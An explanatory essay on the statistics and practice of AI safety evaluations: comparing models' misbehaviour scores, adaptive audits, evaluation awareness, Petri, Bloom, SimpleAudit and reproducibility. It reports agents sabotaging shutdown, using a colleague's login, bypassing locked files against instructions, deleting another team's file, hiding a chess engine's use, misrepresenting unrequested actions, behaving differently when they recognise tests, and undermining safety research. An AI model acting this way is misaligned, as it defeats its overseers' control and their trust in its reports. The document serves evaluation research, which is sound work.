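None of these weighting methods work if the selection rule gives some scenarios zero probability of being chosen. The halving search for an agent's price limit chooses each price with certainty, so every other price has zero probability at that step and no weight can make up for its absence. Researchers have to program some random selection before the test begins, because they can't add the missing probabilities afterwards. EGAP recommends that they also write down the selection algorithm, the stopping rule and the planned bias correction before the test.

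## Comparing scores across models and versions

The methods so far describe one system at a time. Developers also want to know whether a new model behaves worse than the version it replaces or a competitor's model.

Two models' scores can be comparable in three senses. The models may have taken the same tests. Their scores may be on the same scale, so that a 3 means the same for both even if they took different tests. Or the tests may measure the same thing in both models. A fixed suite guarantees comparability only in the first sense. Suppose two models each sabotage shutdown in 10% of runs of the same suite, one because it values staying on and the other because it mistakes some shutdown notices for part of a puzzle. Their identical scores don't show that they value survival equally.

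### Why identical tests help

Scores can vary more between scenarios than between models. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, tested whether three coding agents, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra, did more than the user had asked or allowed. They cut 100 real coding sessions partway and had an auditor model play the user for up to three more exchanges. A judge model then scored what the agent did after the cut, from 1 to 10. The auditor steered each session toward one of three situations: the user only asks questions and never requests a change, the server rejects the agent's login while a colleague's valid one sits in a nearby file, or the agent has to edit a locked file.

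Each model's average score differed by 0.47 to 0.67 points between its highest- and lowest-scoring situations, while models in the same situation never differed by more than 0.43. If each model had faced a different situation, the comparison would mostly have measured differences between situations. Lim and Neo therefore used the same 100 sessions and the same three situations for every model.

Suppose a model's odds of misbehaving in a scenario are the model's inclination divided by the scenario's resistance. The resistance then cancels when two models are compared on the same scenario. If one model has an inclination of 4 and another has 1, the first model's odds are four times the second's in every scenario. Among scenarios where exactly one of them misbehaves, it will be the first model four times as often as the second. The 12 to 3 split in the earlier paired comparison fits this ratio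 exactly.

The gap in percentage points still depends on the scenarios. These two models misbehave 3.8% and 1.0% of the time where resistance is 100, and 80% and 50% of the time where it is 1. In a suite full of resistant scenarios, their rates would be only a few percentage points apart.

### Putting different tests on one scale

An adaptive tester often gives two models different scenarios, so there may be no shared scenarios on which to compare them. Raw misbehavior rates don't help either, because a good adaptive test pushes every model's rate toward 50%. It does this because the scenarios in which a model misbehaves about half the time are the most informative about its tendency to misbehave.

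An item response model, the method that ATLAS uses for tests of ability, solves this problem. The simplest version is the formula above with logarithms. If θ is the logarithm of the model's inclination and *b* the logarithm of the scenario's resistance, the probability that the model shows the behavior is:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

Suppose two models have the same raw misbehavior rate of one half, but all of the first model's tests are at *b* = 2 and all of the second's are at *b* = 0. The probability of misbehavior is one half only when θ equals *b*, so θ is 2 for the first model and 0 for the second. In a scenario at *b* = 1, which neither has been tested on, the formula predicts that the first model will misbehave 73% of the time and the second 27%.

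The prediction depends only on the difference between a model's inclination to misbehave, θ, and a scenario's resistance, *b*, so adding 5 to every θ and every *b* would change nothing. If two models are tested on sets of scenarios that don't overlap, and no model has taken both sets, nobody can tell whether the first misbehaved more because it is more inclined to or because its scenarios were less resistant. A third model that takes both sets can link them. If it misbehaves 73% of the time in the second model's scenarios and 27% in the first model's, the first model's scenarios are 2 units more resistant. A common core, which is a block of scenarios given to every model, also links the sets.

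All of this assumes that a scenario has the same *b* for every model. Even if the third model comes from a different developer and was trained differently, the calculation treats a scenario that is resistant for it as equally resistant for the other two.

### Scenarios that work differently in different models

The shutdown results that Thorstad reviewed contradict this assumption. Without an instruction to allow shutdown, o3 and Grok 4 resisted almost equally often, so they are within one unit of each other on the scale. With the instruction, o3 resisted 2% of the time, from which the formula predicts at most about 5% for Grok 4, but the actual rate was 72%. The instruction reduced resistance far more in o3 than in Grok 4, so no single value of *b* can describe the scenario for both models.

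Lim and Neo found something similar. A model with a higher θ should have the higher rate in every scenario, but each of their three models had the highest rate in a different one. DeepSeek V4 Pro most often used the colleague's login, GPT-5.6 Terra most often got around the file lock, and Kimi K3 most often treated a question as an instruction, at about twice the next model's rate. The login result could be chance, since the models used the login in only 1 to 6 of every 100 sessions. But when the project's instruction file explicitly prohibited bypassing the file lock, Kimi K3 kept doing it and the other two stopped entirely.

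In an adaptive test, a failure like this distorts a model's position. A tester who gave Grok 4 only scenarios without the instruction would place it beside o3, while one who used only scenarios with the instruction would place it nearly five units higher. Researchers can estimate a separate *b* for each family of models, but some scenarios must still work the same way in every family to link their scales.

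A fixed suite doesn't have this problem in the same form, since its average correctly summarizes the scenarios in it. But the gap between two models' scores depends on the suite's mix of scenarios. If o3 and Grok 4 both resist 90% of the time without the instruction, their scores differ by 7 percentage points on a suite that includes the instruction in one scenario out of ten, and by 35 points on a suite that includes it in half.

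### Tendencies that can be too weak or too strong

The formula above works for behavior that becomes more likely as θ rises. Many tendencies can do harm in both directions, and Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, propose a model for these. One of their examples offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth the most on average, $15. A system that is too averse to risk takes the $10, and a reckless one takes the long shot. The scenario therefore has a lower edge *l* and an upper edge *u* in place of a single *b*:

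P = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

Here P is the probability of the right choice. The first σ is close to 0 when θ is far below the lower edge, and the second is close to 0 when θ is far above the upper edge. The number *a* sets how sharp the edges are, and A scales the curve so that it reaches exactly 1 in the middle of the band. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also sharpen the edges of narrow bands to keep the probability at each edge near one half. If the upper edge goes to infinity, the formula becomes the ordinary one-sided model.

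In the gambling example, the band runs from −3 to 1, where higher numbers mean more risk aversion. With a basic sharpness of 1, a system at −1 always chooses correctly, a system at 1 does so 54% of the time, and systems at 2 and −4 both do so 17% of the time. A wrong choice therefore doesn't show whether a system is too cautious or too reckless. A scenario with a band from 0 to 4 would distinguish the last two systems, because the one at 2 would always choose correctly and the one at −4 almost never would.

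Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote about 250 multiple-choice questions for each of four tendencies: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, introversion, and making claims about things one doesn't know. GPT-4.1 set the edges for each question using a written rubric. Because the edges come from the question's text rather than from other models' answers, a model's position doesn't depend on which other models took the test. The comparison therefore relies on GPT-4.1's judgment as annotator instead of on the assumption that tests work alike in all models.

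The researchers tested twelve models, both without a system prompt and with prompts that told the model which way and how strongly to lean, on a scale from −3 to 3. Without a prompt, Llama 3.2 scored −2.79 on risk, which is extremely risk-seeking, and a small DeepSeek model scored 1.10. For most models and tendencies, the estimated position followed the prompt closely. One exception was an estimate of −13.68 for OpenAI's o1, with a margin of error of 393, so the test could not determine the model's position.

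Positions also helped a little in predicting behavior on other tests. On six existing benchmarks not built around a tendency, the researchers trained a program to predict which questions a model would get right from the capabilities each question demands. They then added the tendencies each question demands. On benchmarks the program hadn't seen in training, this raised the probability that it ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure by 0.019 on average. On benchmarks it had seen, the gain was 0.0015, which could be chance.

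*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, October 2026) provides the materials to do this for 28 tendencies, with 8,376 questions. The tendencies range from risk aversion and the need for power to the "Big Five" personality traits and values such as tradition and security. GPT-4o wrote each question to have a particular band, and GPT-5.1 judged the band without seeing the intended one. The intended and judged bands matched at both edges for 30.5% of the questions and were within one level at both edges for 83.2%.

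An error of one level is large on a seven-level scale. If every band were one level too high, every model's position would be too, and comparisons between models would still be valid. But models answer different questions in an adaptive test, so if the errors vary from question to question, the models' positions will shift by different amounts. Romero and colleagues check only the questions and don't estimate the position of any AI system.

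### Whether a position on a scale is a goal

A position on a scale is sometimes close to a goal hypothesis. In the price example, the agent's limit is both, because the candidate goals differ only in strength.

An agent could score high on a scale for need for power because it wants control, because control helps it finish its tasks, or because it imitates ambitious characters in its training data. All three would make it choose the powerful option in the same questions, so the score predicts its behavior in similar questions but doesn't show which explanation is right. To separate them, a tester needs scenarios in which control doesn't help with the task, or in which no ambitious character would fit. The battery has separate scales for the *need* for power, meaning personal impact or control, and for power as a *value*, meaning status and control over people or resources for their own sake.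 Romero and colleagues separate the two because research on human psychology does, and add that nobody has yet shown whether the distinction holds for artificial agents.

Prompts easily moved the positions, which is another reason for caution. If one sentence in the system prompt can shift a position from one end of the scale to the other, that position reflects the model together with its instructions. A goal of the model itself should show up across many different instructions, so a tester would want to know which positions stay stable across them.

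### How fixed suites lose their comparability

The main argument for a fixed suite is that scores from different years can be compared because the tests are the same, but this comparison can mislead even if the suite is unchanged. Suppose last year's model misbehaved in 20% of the scenarios and this year's in 5%. The new model may have improved. Or it may recognize three quarters of the scenarios and behave well in those, while still misbehaving in 20% of the rest, which also gives 5% overall.

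A model may recognize a scenario because it saw it in training. Published scenarios can end up in the training data of later models, and developers may also train directly on behavior that resembles a benchmark. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them. Information can also leak during the test. NIST, the US standards agency, uses the term *solution contamination* for cases where an agent solves a task with information that the evaluators didn't intend it to have and that it wouldn't have in the situation the test imitates.

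A model can also recognize a test it has never seen, because the setup looks artificial. Anthropic used to report results on three kinds of extreme scenarios, which tested whether a model would commit blackmail, attempt a murder or frame someone for a financial crime. In October 2025 it withheld the full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model's output in all three often included remarks that it was being tested (quoted in Willison, 2025). Because the suite consisted of many similar variants, Anthropic assumed that the model also recognized the ones where its output included no such remark.

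Counting how often a model remarks on being tested is a poor measure of how often it recognizes a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the system card (the safety report that a developer publishes with a model) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model made about 30% more such remarks than Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's automated audit. Anthropic attributed the increase mostly to more frequent refusals and a change in how the model worded them. Using tools that read the model's internal states, Anthropic found that the model privately considered it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts.

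The newest figures use a stricter measure, in which Anthropic counts a transcript only if the model's internal states connect its suspicion of a test to a specific choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports figures on this measure of 32% for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic reported in the Claude Sonnet 5 card that evaluation awareness had so far had only modest effects on behavior. cheema objects that the Mythos 5.2 card gives little or no estimate of the effect's size or even its direction.

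Suppose Opus 5 and Mythos 5.2 both misbehaved in 4% of audit transcripts, and neither ever misbehaved where awareness had shaped a choice. Their rates in the remaining transcripts would be 5.9% and 7.0% respectively, so equal scores would hide a difference of about a fifth. By this rough calculation, the difference is enough to reverse a close ranking but not to explain a large improvement. It could be larger if a model's awareness also affects its behavior in transcripts below the threshold.

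System cards mostly use the audit to rank releases. Anthropic described Opus 5 as its most aligned model to date on the audit, ahead of Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. In the September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic called that model a slight regression from Opus 5 on overall misaligned behavior but an improvement on Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. Test awareness probably doesn't explain the regression. It was slightly higher in Mythos 5.1, so if it improves behavior in tests, the true gap with Opus 5 would be a little larger.

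An auditor model writes the audit's conversations, and Anthropic has changed the auditor between releases, so the audit isn't a fixed suite. Anthropic previously used a version of its previous best model with reduced guardrails. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, another summary of that card, reports that for Mythos Preview, Anthropic used both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview itself as auditors and judges, and that the trends in the scores were the same with either. This comparison covers a change of auditor at one release and would need to be repeated each time the auditor changes.

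### Petri 2.0

The first version of Anthropic's tool Petri tested 14 models using 111 seed instructions, which are short descriptions of a scenario for the auditor to create. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest score for misaligned behavior, slightly below GPT-5's, but Anthropic noted that Sonnet 4.5's tendency to speculate about being tested complicated the comparison.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) includes changes meant to make its scenarios look less like tests. A classifier checks each message the auditor writes, and the auditor has to rewrite any that are too implausible. The researchers also edited existing seeds by hand. They added specific names and places, cut language that implied nobody was watching, made opportunities for bad behavior subtler, and moved those opportunities later in the conversation. They left in cues that a scenario needs, such as giving the model unusual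 authority, since removing those would change what it tests.

Anthropic tested two changes, rewritten seeds and a classifier, on ten target models. On the Claude models, the rewritten seeds alone reduced evaluation awareness by a median of 21.7%, the classifier alone by 37.2% and the two together by 47.3%. These figures count only awareness that the models put into words. Anthropic expects unspoken awareness to fall as well but has no firm evidence of how much.

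Between the original Petri and Petri 2.0, rates of misaligned behavior stayed broadly similar for most models, but several showed less unprompted initiative (drastic actions nobody had asked for). The researchers read the transcripts and found that this was likely because some targets missed or ignored the subtler opportunities to act. If a new model scores lower on initiative in Petri 2.0 than its predecessor did in the original, the new seeds could explain the drop. A valid comparison requires running both models on the same version, which a developer can no longer do after retiring the older one.

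The new version also added 70 seeds, for a total of 181. Two auditors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, each ran every seed once on every target, which produced 362 transcripts per target. Three judges, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, then scored each transcript from 0 to 1 on a list of behaviors, which produced 1,086 sets of scores per target. These provide less evidence than 1,086 independent observations would, because three judges score each transcript and the two conversations from each seed share its premise.

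Anthropic warns that the scores are meaningful mainly in relation to each other, because their absolute values depend on the largely arbitrary number of seeds that could plausibly bring out a given behavior. Suppose 18 of the original 111 seeds give a target a chance to deceive, and it deceives in a fifth of those, for an average of 3.2%. If none of the 70 new seeds offers such a chance, the average falls to 2.0% with no change in the model. Rankings are safer than absolute values, but adding seeds can change those too if models are weak in different scenarios, as the models Lim and Neo tested were.

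Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had the best results overall, and newer models generally did better than their predecessors. Grok 4 deceived users at an elevated rate. It often took an action that nobody had requested and then misrepresented it when the user asked. The GPT models had the lowest rates of unprompted initiative, so they would seldom have had such an action to hide, which may partly explain their lower deception scores. A fairer comparison of honesty would include only conversations in which the model had done something it might conceal.

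Lim and Neo also tried to make audits realistic, by continuing real sessions instead of inventing everything. A judge compared audit transcripts with real ones and picked the more realistic. It picked the continuations 42% of the time, the sessions they came from 43% of the time, and audits that Petri had built from scratch 29% of the time. In 900 audits, the target expressed suspicion five times that it was being tested, but never stated outright that it was. The sessions come from a public dataset, though, so later models may have been trained on them.

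### Gray Swan's tracker

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that it runs on each new model. The tracker includes a measure of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, with results for 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file that another team was still using. The company keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data.

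OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and its GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, compared with 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The large differences are much more informative than the small ones. A model can average 62.8% over 25 scenarios only if it cheats in at least 16 of them, but it can score 0.8% by cheating a fifth of the time in one scenario and never in the others. A single scenario could therefore decide which of the two GPT-6.2 models scores lower.

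Keeping the items private protects against leakage, but a model may still recognize an unfamiliar test. It also leaves open whether "cheating" means the same thing for every model. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) asked an earlier Astra model to play chess against a strong program, in a test of "your ability to play chess". The model used a chess engine in all 20 attempts and never mentioned this in its final answer. When Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" as what the model could work out for itself, it used the engine in none of five attempts. The original rate may have measured how the model interpreted an ambiguous phrase, although its failure to mention the engine makes an innocent misreading less likely. The model may also have taken the definition as a sign that someone would check. A model that interpreted "ability" more narrowly would have scored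 0% on the original wording, even if it were just as willing to break a rule it had understood.

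## Rerunning and checking the tests from outside

Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which also prevents outsiders from checking its cheating rates. How much an outsider needs to see depends on what they want to check and whether the tests were adaptive.

Outsiders can recompute a conclusion from the logs, rerun the same procedure on fresh samples, or test the conclusion with their own scenarios or methods. These checks catch different mistakes. In the shutdown case, recomputing would show whether o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of Palisade's 100 runs, and rerunning would show whether new runs give a similar rate. Neither would reveal the ambiguity in the instructions, which the DeepMind team found through its own investigation.

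| Check | What an outsider needs for a fixed suite | What adaptive testing adds |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute from the logs | Every scenario and response, the response model, the priors | The full test path in order, including abandoned runs, and the selection rule if the claim includes an error rate |
| Rerun on fresh samples | The scenarios, the number of runs, the versions and settings of the target and judge models | The selection rule, the priors and response model if the rule uses them, the auditor's version, the random seeds |
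| Use an independent route | A precise goal hypothesis and access to the target | Nothing more |

Recomputing is only a little harder for an adaptive test. If the design is ignorable, an outsider can recompute the likelihood ratio from the full sequence of tests and results, and needs the selection rule only to check an error rate. Full transcripts are more useful than scores because an outsider can have a different judge model score them.

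Rerunning is much harder. Take the agent that would give up 10 points to stay on and responds wrongly 10% of the time. If two teams each run the four-test search on it, they will report the same limit only 45% of the time, and about as often they won't test the same four amounts. Two runs of the fixed suite will also seldom match in every response, but both teams test all fifteen amounts, so they can compare responses one by one. Two adaptive searches may have only one amount in common. Publishing the random seed lets an outsider reproduce the tester's random choices but not the agent's responses, and different responses lead to different tests.

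Testing a hypothesis independently requires the least from the original tester, but the hypothesis has to be precise. An adaptive audit may end in a summary such as "The model seems protective of itself," which nobody could confirm or refute because it predicts no particular response in a new scenario.

### Rerunning Bloom

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source tool from Anthropic that turns a description of one behavior into a set of tests. In four stages, language models study the description, write scenarios, play the user and the tools in each scenario, and score the transcripts from 1 to 10. A configuration file called a seed (not a random seed or Petri's seed instructions) records the behavior description, the models used at each stage and the other settings. Two runs of the same seed can produce different scenarios, and the conversations differ too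 because the model playing the user adapts to the target. Anthropic recommends always citing Bloom's figures with the seed.

Checking a rerun of Bloom therefore means comparing rates rather than transcripts. Gupta and colleagues generated three suites of 100 conversations for each combination of 16 models and four behaviors, including self-preservation. The share of conversations that scored at least 7 was mostly similar across the three suites. Chance alone causes some variation. If the true rate is 50%, the rates from suites of 100 will have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points.

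They also ran individual scenarios five times each. Scores were steady across runs for scenarios that almost always or almost never brought out the behavior, but varied widely for those in between. Adaptive tests focus on the scenarios in between, so their individual results will be the hardest to repeat.

To test whether Bloom's measurements are valid, Gupta and colleagues used system prompts to give Claude models ten quirks, such as flattering users or defending inanimate objects. Bloom distinguished the quirky model from the ordinary one for nine of the ten quirks. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often. The test was fairly easy because Bloom's starting description of each quirk was the same text used to create it. Someone investigating an unknown goal has no such description.

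A test's result can depend as much on which model runs the conversations as on the quirk being tested. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote scenarios for three of the quirks, four different models ran the conversations, and Opus 4.1 scored every transcript. One quirk was to become more and more upbeat during a conversation. For that quirk, the average scores of the quirky and ordinary models differed by only 1 point when GPT-5 ran the conversations, compared with about 6 points for the other three models. A team with the same scenarios, target and judge that used only GPT-5 to run the conversations could have concluded that the quirk barely existed.

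For exact comparisons, Bloom has a static mode that gives every model an identical system prompt and user message. This mode works only for conversations with a single exchange, because any later message would have to respond to what the tested model said. It therefore can't reproduce Bloom's self-preservation tests, which run for five turns. Gupta and colleagues also advise against using Bloom for experiments that change exactly one word between versions, the kind of comparison that most clearly distinguishes two hypotheses about a model's goal.

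Bloom has also provided a partly independent check on Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which ranked four Claude models by how often they favored themselves when judging and found Sonnet 4.5 the least biased. Bloom gave the same ranking when it started from examples that copied the system card's format. Sonnet 4.5 remained the least biased when Gupta and colleagues varied the examples, the conversation length and the evaluator's reasoning effort. The order of the other three models changed with reasoning effort, so only the finding about Sonnet 4.5 is secure.

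### SimpleAudit

A Norwegian public agency that wants to know which of several models is safest may find no safety benchmark in Norwegian. Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) built SimpleAudit for this situation and describe it in *When No Benchmark Exists*. An auditor model questions the target for a fixed number of turns, and a judge model rates the target's behavior from 0 (the worst failure) to 4 (safe). SimpleAudit rescales the average rating to a score from 0 to 100. Gautam and colleagues treat any change to the scenario pack, rubric, auditor, judge, sampling setup or number of reruns as creating a new instrument, whose scores are not directly comparable with the old ones.

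Because they had no correct answers to check the scores against, they required the scores to separate models known to differ in safety, depend more on the target than on the auditor or judge, and stabilize over repeated runs. To test the first requirement, they compared ordinary models with versions altered to remove the tendency to refuse harmful requests. A randomly chosen run of the ordinary version scored higher than a randomly chosen run of the altered version 89% to 100% of the time, depending on which model filled each role.

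They then measured how much of the variation in scores each role accounts for once the effects of the others are removed. The figure was 0.52 for the target, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge (these don't have to add up to 1). The target's figure is higher partly because the altered models were very different from the ordinary ones. Among the ordinary models alone, the figures were 0.86, 0.73 and 0.69, so the choice of auditor mattered almost as much as which model was under test. An agency choosing between similar products is closer to this case than to the one that includes the altered models.

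For an ordinary model, a single-run score differed from the ten-run average by 8.3 points on average, and a nine-run average differed by 0.9. Gautam and colleagues conclude that scores are stable to within about a point after ten runs. But a nine-run average differs from the ten-run average only because it leaves out one run, so that difference has to be one ninth of the single-run difference, however noisy the test is. If someone else repeated all ten runs, their average for a scenario would typically differ from the first by roughly 4 points. Scores averaged over a whole pack should be steadier, so ten runs may still be enough to detect the differences of 5 to 20 points that Gautam and colleagues have in mind.

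Petri met the same three requirements on at least one of its 38 scoring dimensions, using about 1.7 times as many tokens per run. For an outside checker, the tools differ mainly in what they fix in advance. SimpleAudit records one pack, one rubric and one way of calculating the score, while Petri lets users choose which dimensions to report and how to combine them. This suits exploration, but an outsider needs to know whether the tester made those choices before or after seeing the scores.

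### When the auditor is retired

When a language model runs an adaptive audit, that model is most of the selection rule. Once its developer withdraws it, outsiders can still use the logs to recompute the likelihood ratio and rescore the transcripts, but nobody can rerun the audit or simulate it to calculate its error rate. Sending the auditor's old messages to a new target doesn't solve the problem, because after the first reply those messages respond to things the new target never said.

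Old scores also stop being useful as a baseline unless someone runs both auditors on the same targets before the old one becomes unavailable, as Anthropic did for Mythos Preview. The comparison has to cover each behavior separately, because an average over many behaviors could hide a failure like GPT-5's in Bloom, where it nearly missed the upbeat quirk.

Auditors with downloadable weights avoid this problem, because anyone can keep a copy. SimpleAudit can run entirely on such models, so an outside reviewer could repeat an audit years later. But this limits the choice of auditor. According to Gautam and colleagues, an auditor that is too weak puts too little pressure on the target, and one that is too strong lowers every model's score. With GPT-5 as auditor, the differences between ordinary models mostly disappeared.

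This complicates their suggestion that a reviewer who suspects the auditor was weak could rerun the test with a stronger one and publish a counter-result. A company whose model had lost a comparison could also choose a very strong auditor, make all the models look equally bad, and call the original difference an artifact. Both sides would need to say in advance how they will choose the auditor.

### Training on the tests and fishing for results

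Developers can game fixed and adaptive tests in different ways. A developer can train a model on a public fixed suite, and outsiders can't rerun a private one. Bloom partly solves this problem, since anyone can use a published seed to generate new scenarios that no model has seen. But a developer can also use that seed to generate thousands of scenarios and train on them. The model would then behave well in new scenarios of the same kind, whether or not its goal had changed.

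An adaptive tester can be suspected of trying different settings until one gives the desired result. Bloom's users choose a model for each stage, the reasoning effort, the number of turns and the examples. Suppose a procedure wrongly attributes a survival goal 5% of the time, and a tester tries ten independent configurations on an agent that has no such goal. There is about a 40% chance that at least one will give the wrong answer. A critic might keep trying configurations until one shows misbehavior, and a developer might stop an audit of its own model as soon as the results look good.

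Testers can publish the selection rule in advance, or commit to it without revealing it. To commit, the tester posts a cryptographic hash of the file containing the rule, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the file, and releases the file after the test. This keeps the developer from training against the rule before the test and lets others check that the tester didn't change it. The hashed file should also specify the random seed, the auditor's version and the stopping rule.

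### What medicines regulators require

Drug companies also run adaptive trials, for example to drop the weaker of two doses partway through. FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) is the US version of a draft by the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and industry agree on common rules. It defines a trial as adaptive only if the protocol sets out the possible changes before the trial begins. The draft warns that adjusting the number of participants to the interim results can more than double the false-positive rate if the analysis ignores the adjustment.

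Before a trial, the company has to document what may change, when it will look at the data, the rule it expects to use for each decision, and who will have access to interim results. After the trial, it has to report the decisions it made, say whether it followed the rule and, if not, why, and submit the minutes of the committee that monitored the data. If it used simulations to study the design, it has to report their details, including the starting seed. An outsider with equivalent documents for an AI audit could recompute the result and, if the models were still available, rerun the procedure.

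The draft doesn't require companies to follow the rule mechanically. For example, a company might plan to keep the more effective dose, then find a safety problem with it in the interim data. The draft therefore generally recommends analyses that remain valid if the company departs from the rule. In AI testing, a likelihood ratio remains valid as long as the departure depends only on the record. The draft also allows companies to keep details of the rule in restricted documents, which protects a trial much as a hash protects an AI test. For exploratory trials, it accepts general principles instead of a specific rule, because separate trials will usually confirm the findings.

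E20 is not yet binding. The FDA marked its September 2025 version "Not for implementation", and the draft leaves existing regional guidance in force. In the United States, that includes a 2019 FDA guidance that clarified how much companies have to specify in advance, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals*, on ICH's June 2026 assembly, reports a final guideline on good clinical practice but none on adaptive trials. ICH scheduled its next assembly for November 17 and 18, 2026.

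Pharmaceutical industry groups have complained that justifying an adaptive trial design seems to take more effort than justifying a fixed one (Eglovitch, 2026, *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*). AI testers could make the same complaint with some reason, since a fixed test suite can also be the product of months of unreported revisions.

Committing to a procedure in advance is weaker protection in AI testing than in medicine. A drug company can't easily run a trial ten times in secret, because each one takes hundreds of patients and many doctors. But anyone with access to a language model can run a procedure a thousand times overnight, commit to the version that gave the desired result, then run it once more in public. A commitment is therefore most convincing when made before the target model is available, as Thomas and colleagues propose.

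### What developers disclose

Current reports on AI evaluations usually fall well short of this standard. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form to accompany evaluation results. The form would record who the auditors were, how they were chosen and paid, what access and resources they had, what they evaluated and how, and who reviewed the work. It would also include the evaluation's assumptions and limitations and a justification of its methods.

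Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on frontier systems, published from 2023 to early 2025, from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive). The scores measure how much a report discloses, not how good the evaluation was. The average was 1.25 for what the auditors evaluated, 0.35 for access and resources, and 0.15 for the integrity of the process, which includes conflicts of interest. Only seven reports specified the auditors' resources. Of the 21 governance frameworks that Staufer and colleagues examined, only 2 call for disclosure of auditors' access and resources.

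None of the 20 reports listed what would make its results obsolete, such as further training of the model. A report on an adaptive audit should also list the auditor's retirement, which would make obsolete at least any claim that outsiders can rerun the test. Audit cards leave technical details to guidance on each type of evaluation, so a card for an adaptive test would also need the selection rule and the full test path, though a card can't guarantee that what it discloses is true.

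More recent documents have similar gaps. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that outsiders can't reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results, because these depend on Anthropic's internal testing software, proprietary methods, large computing budgets or settings that the public interface doesn't offer. Simula found similar practices at OpenAI and Google, and judged that Anthropic disclosed more than either about comparisons with other models and about test material in the training data. Three contributors to the analysis also helped write the SimpleAudit paper, which promotes an alternative to Anthropic's approach, but the obstacles they list are specific enough for others to check.

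Publishing the test software would not remove all of these obstacles. Simula reports that Anthropic added a safeguard that lowers the model's performance on advanced tasks without telling users. An outsider who ran the same test through the public service might unknowingly be testing a different system. When Simula published its analysis, outsiders couldn't test the models, because Anthropic had shut both down for all users in response to a US export-control order.

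An outside body with the developer's cooperation can do more. In a test included in the same system card, UK AISI found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Simula objects that the card reports this quietly beneath a reassuring headline. This suggests that outside testing can reveal unwelcome results even when the developer publishes them, but the developer still decides how prominently they appear.

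### Petri's move to Meridian Labs

Outsiders also have reason to care who maintains a testing tool, because whoever controls its default scenarios, scoring instructions and updates can affect every result it produces. Anthropic built Petri and uses it to assess its own models. With the third version, Anthropic handed development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that works on AI evaluation, so that Petri would be independent of any AI company. Gautam and colleagues similarly argue that rerunning a test is a real check only if the model's vendor doesn't control the test.

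Petri 3.0 also separates the auditor from the target, so users can change one without the other. It incorporates Bloom for closer study of a single behavior. An add-on called Dish runs tests with the system prompt and surrounding software that the target uses in real deployments. This should make it harder for the target to recognize the tests, but outsiders can match the developer's test only if they have the same prompt and software.

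The move doesn't change who owns the models Petri uses as auditors, and Meridian Labs can't keep a company's model available after the company withdraws it.

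## Designs that mix fixed and adaptive testing

Some designs fall between a fixed suite and a test that changes after every response. Researchers can run scenarios in batches and adapt only between batches, or give every system a few identical scenarios and tailor the rest. They can also use adaptive search to find good scenarios and then keep them fixed, or let a program choose scenarios from a bank that outsiders can inspect. Each design gives up some of the efficiency of full adaptivity, but its results are easier to compare, analyze or check.

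### Testing in stages

In a staged test, researchers run a batch of scenarios, look at all the results, and then choose the next batch. For example, the agent that would give up between 0 and 15 points to stay switched on has sixteen possible limits. A first batch tests whether it would give up 4, 8 and 12 points, which divides the limits into four groups of four. An agent with a limit of 10 gives up 4 and 8 points but refuses to give up 12, so its limit is between 8 and 11. A second batch of 9, 10 and 11 then finds it. This takes six tests, compared with four for a tester who runs them one at a time and fifteen for a fixed suite.

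With *n* ordered hypotheses and *r* stages, each stage divides the remaining candidates into *n*^(1/*r*) groups, which takes one test fewer than the number of groups. For 256 hypotheses, the totals are:

| Stages | Tests in each stage | Total tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (fixed suite) | 255 | 255 |
| 2 | 15 | 30 |
| 4 | 3 | 12 |
| 8 (one at a time) | 1 | 8 |

Adding a second stage saves 225 tests. Going from four stages to eight saves only four more and takes twice as long.

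Testing in stages also makes the selection rule easy to write down. With sixteen hypotheses, an agent that follows its limit can respond to the first batch in only four ways, so researchers can publish all four second batches before the test begins. Anyone can then check those batches, and researchers need to simulate only a few paths to estimate the error rate.

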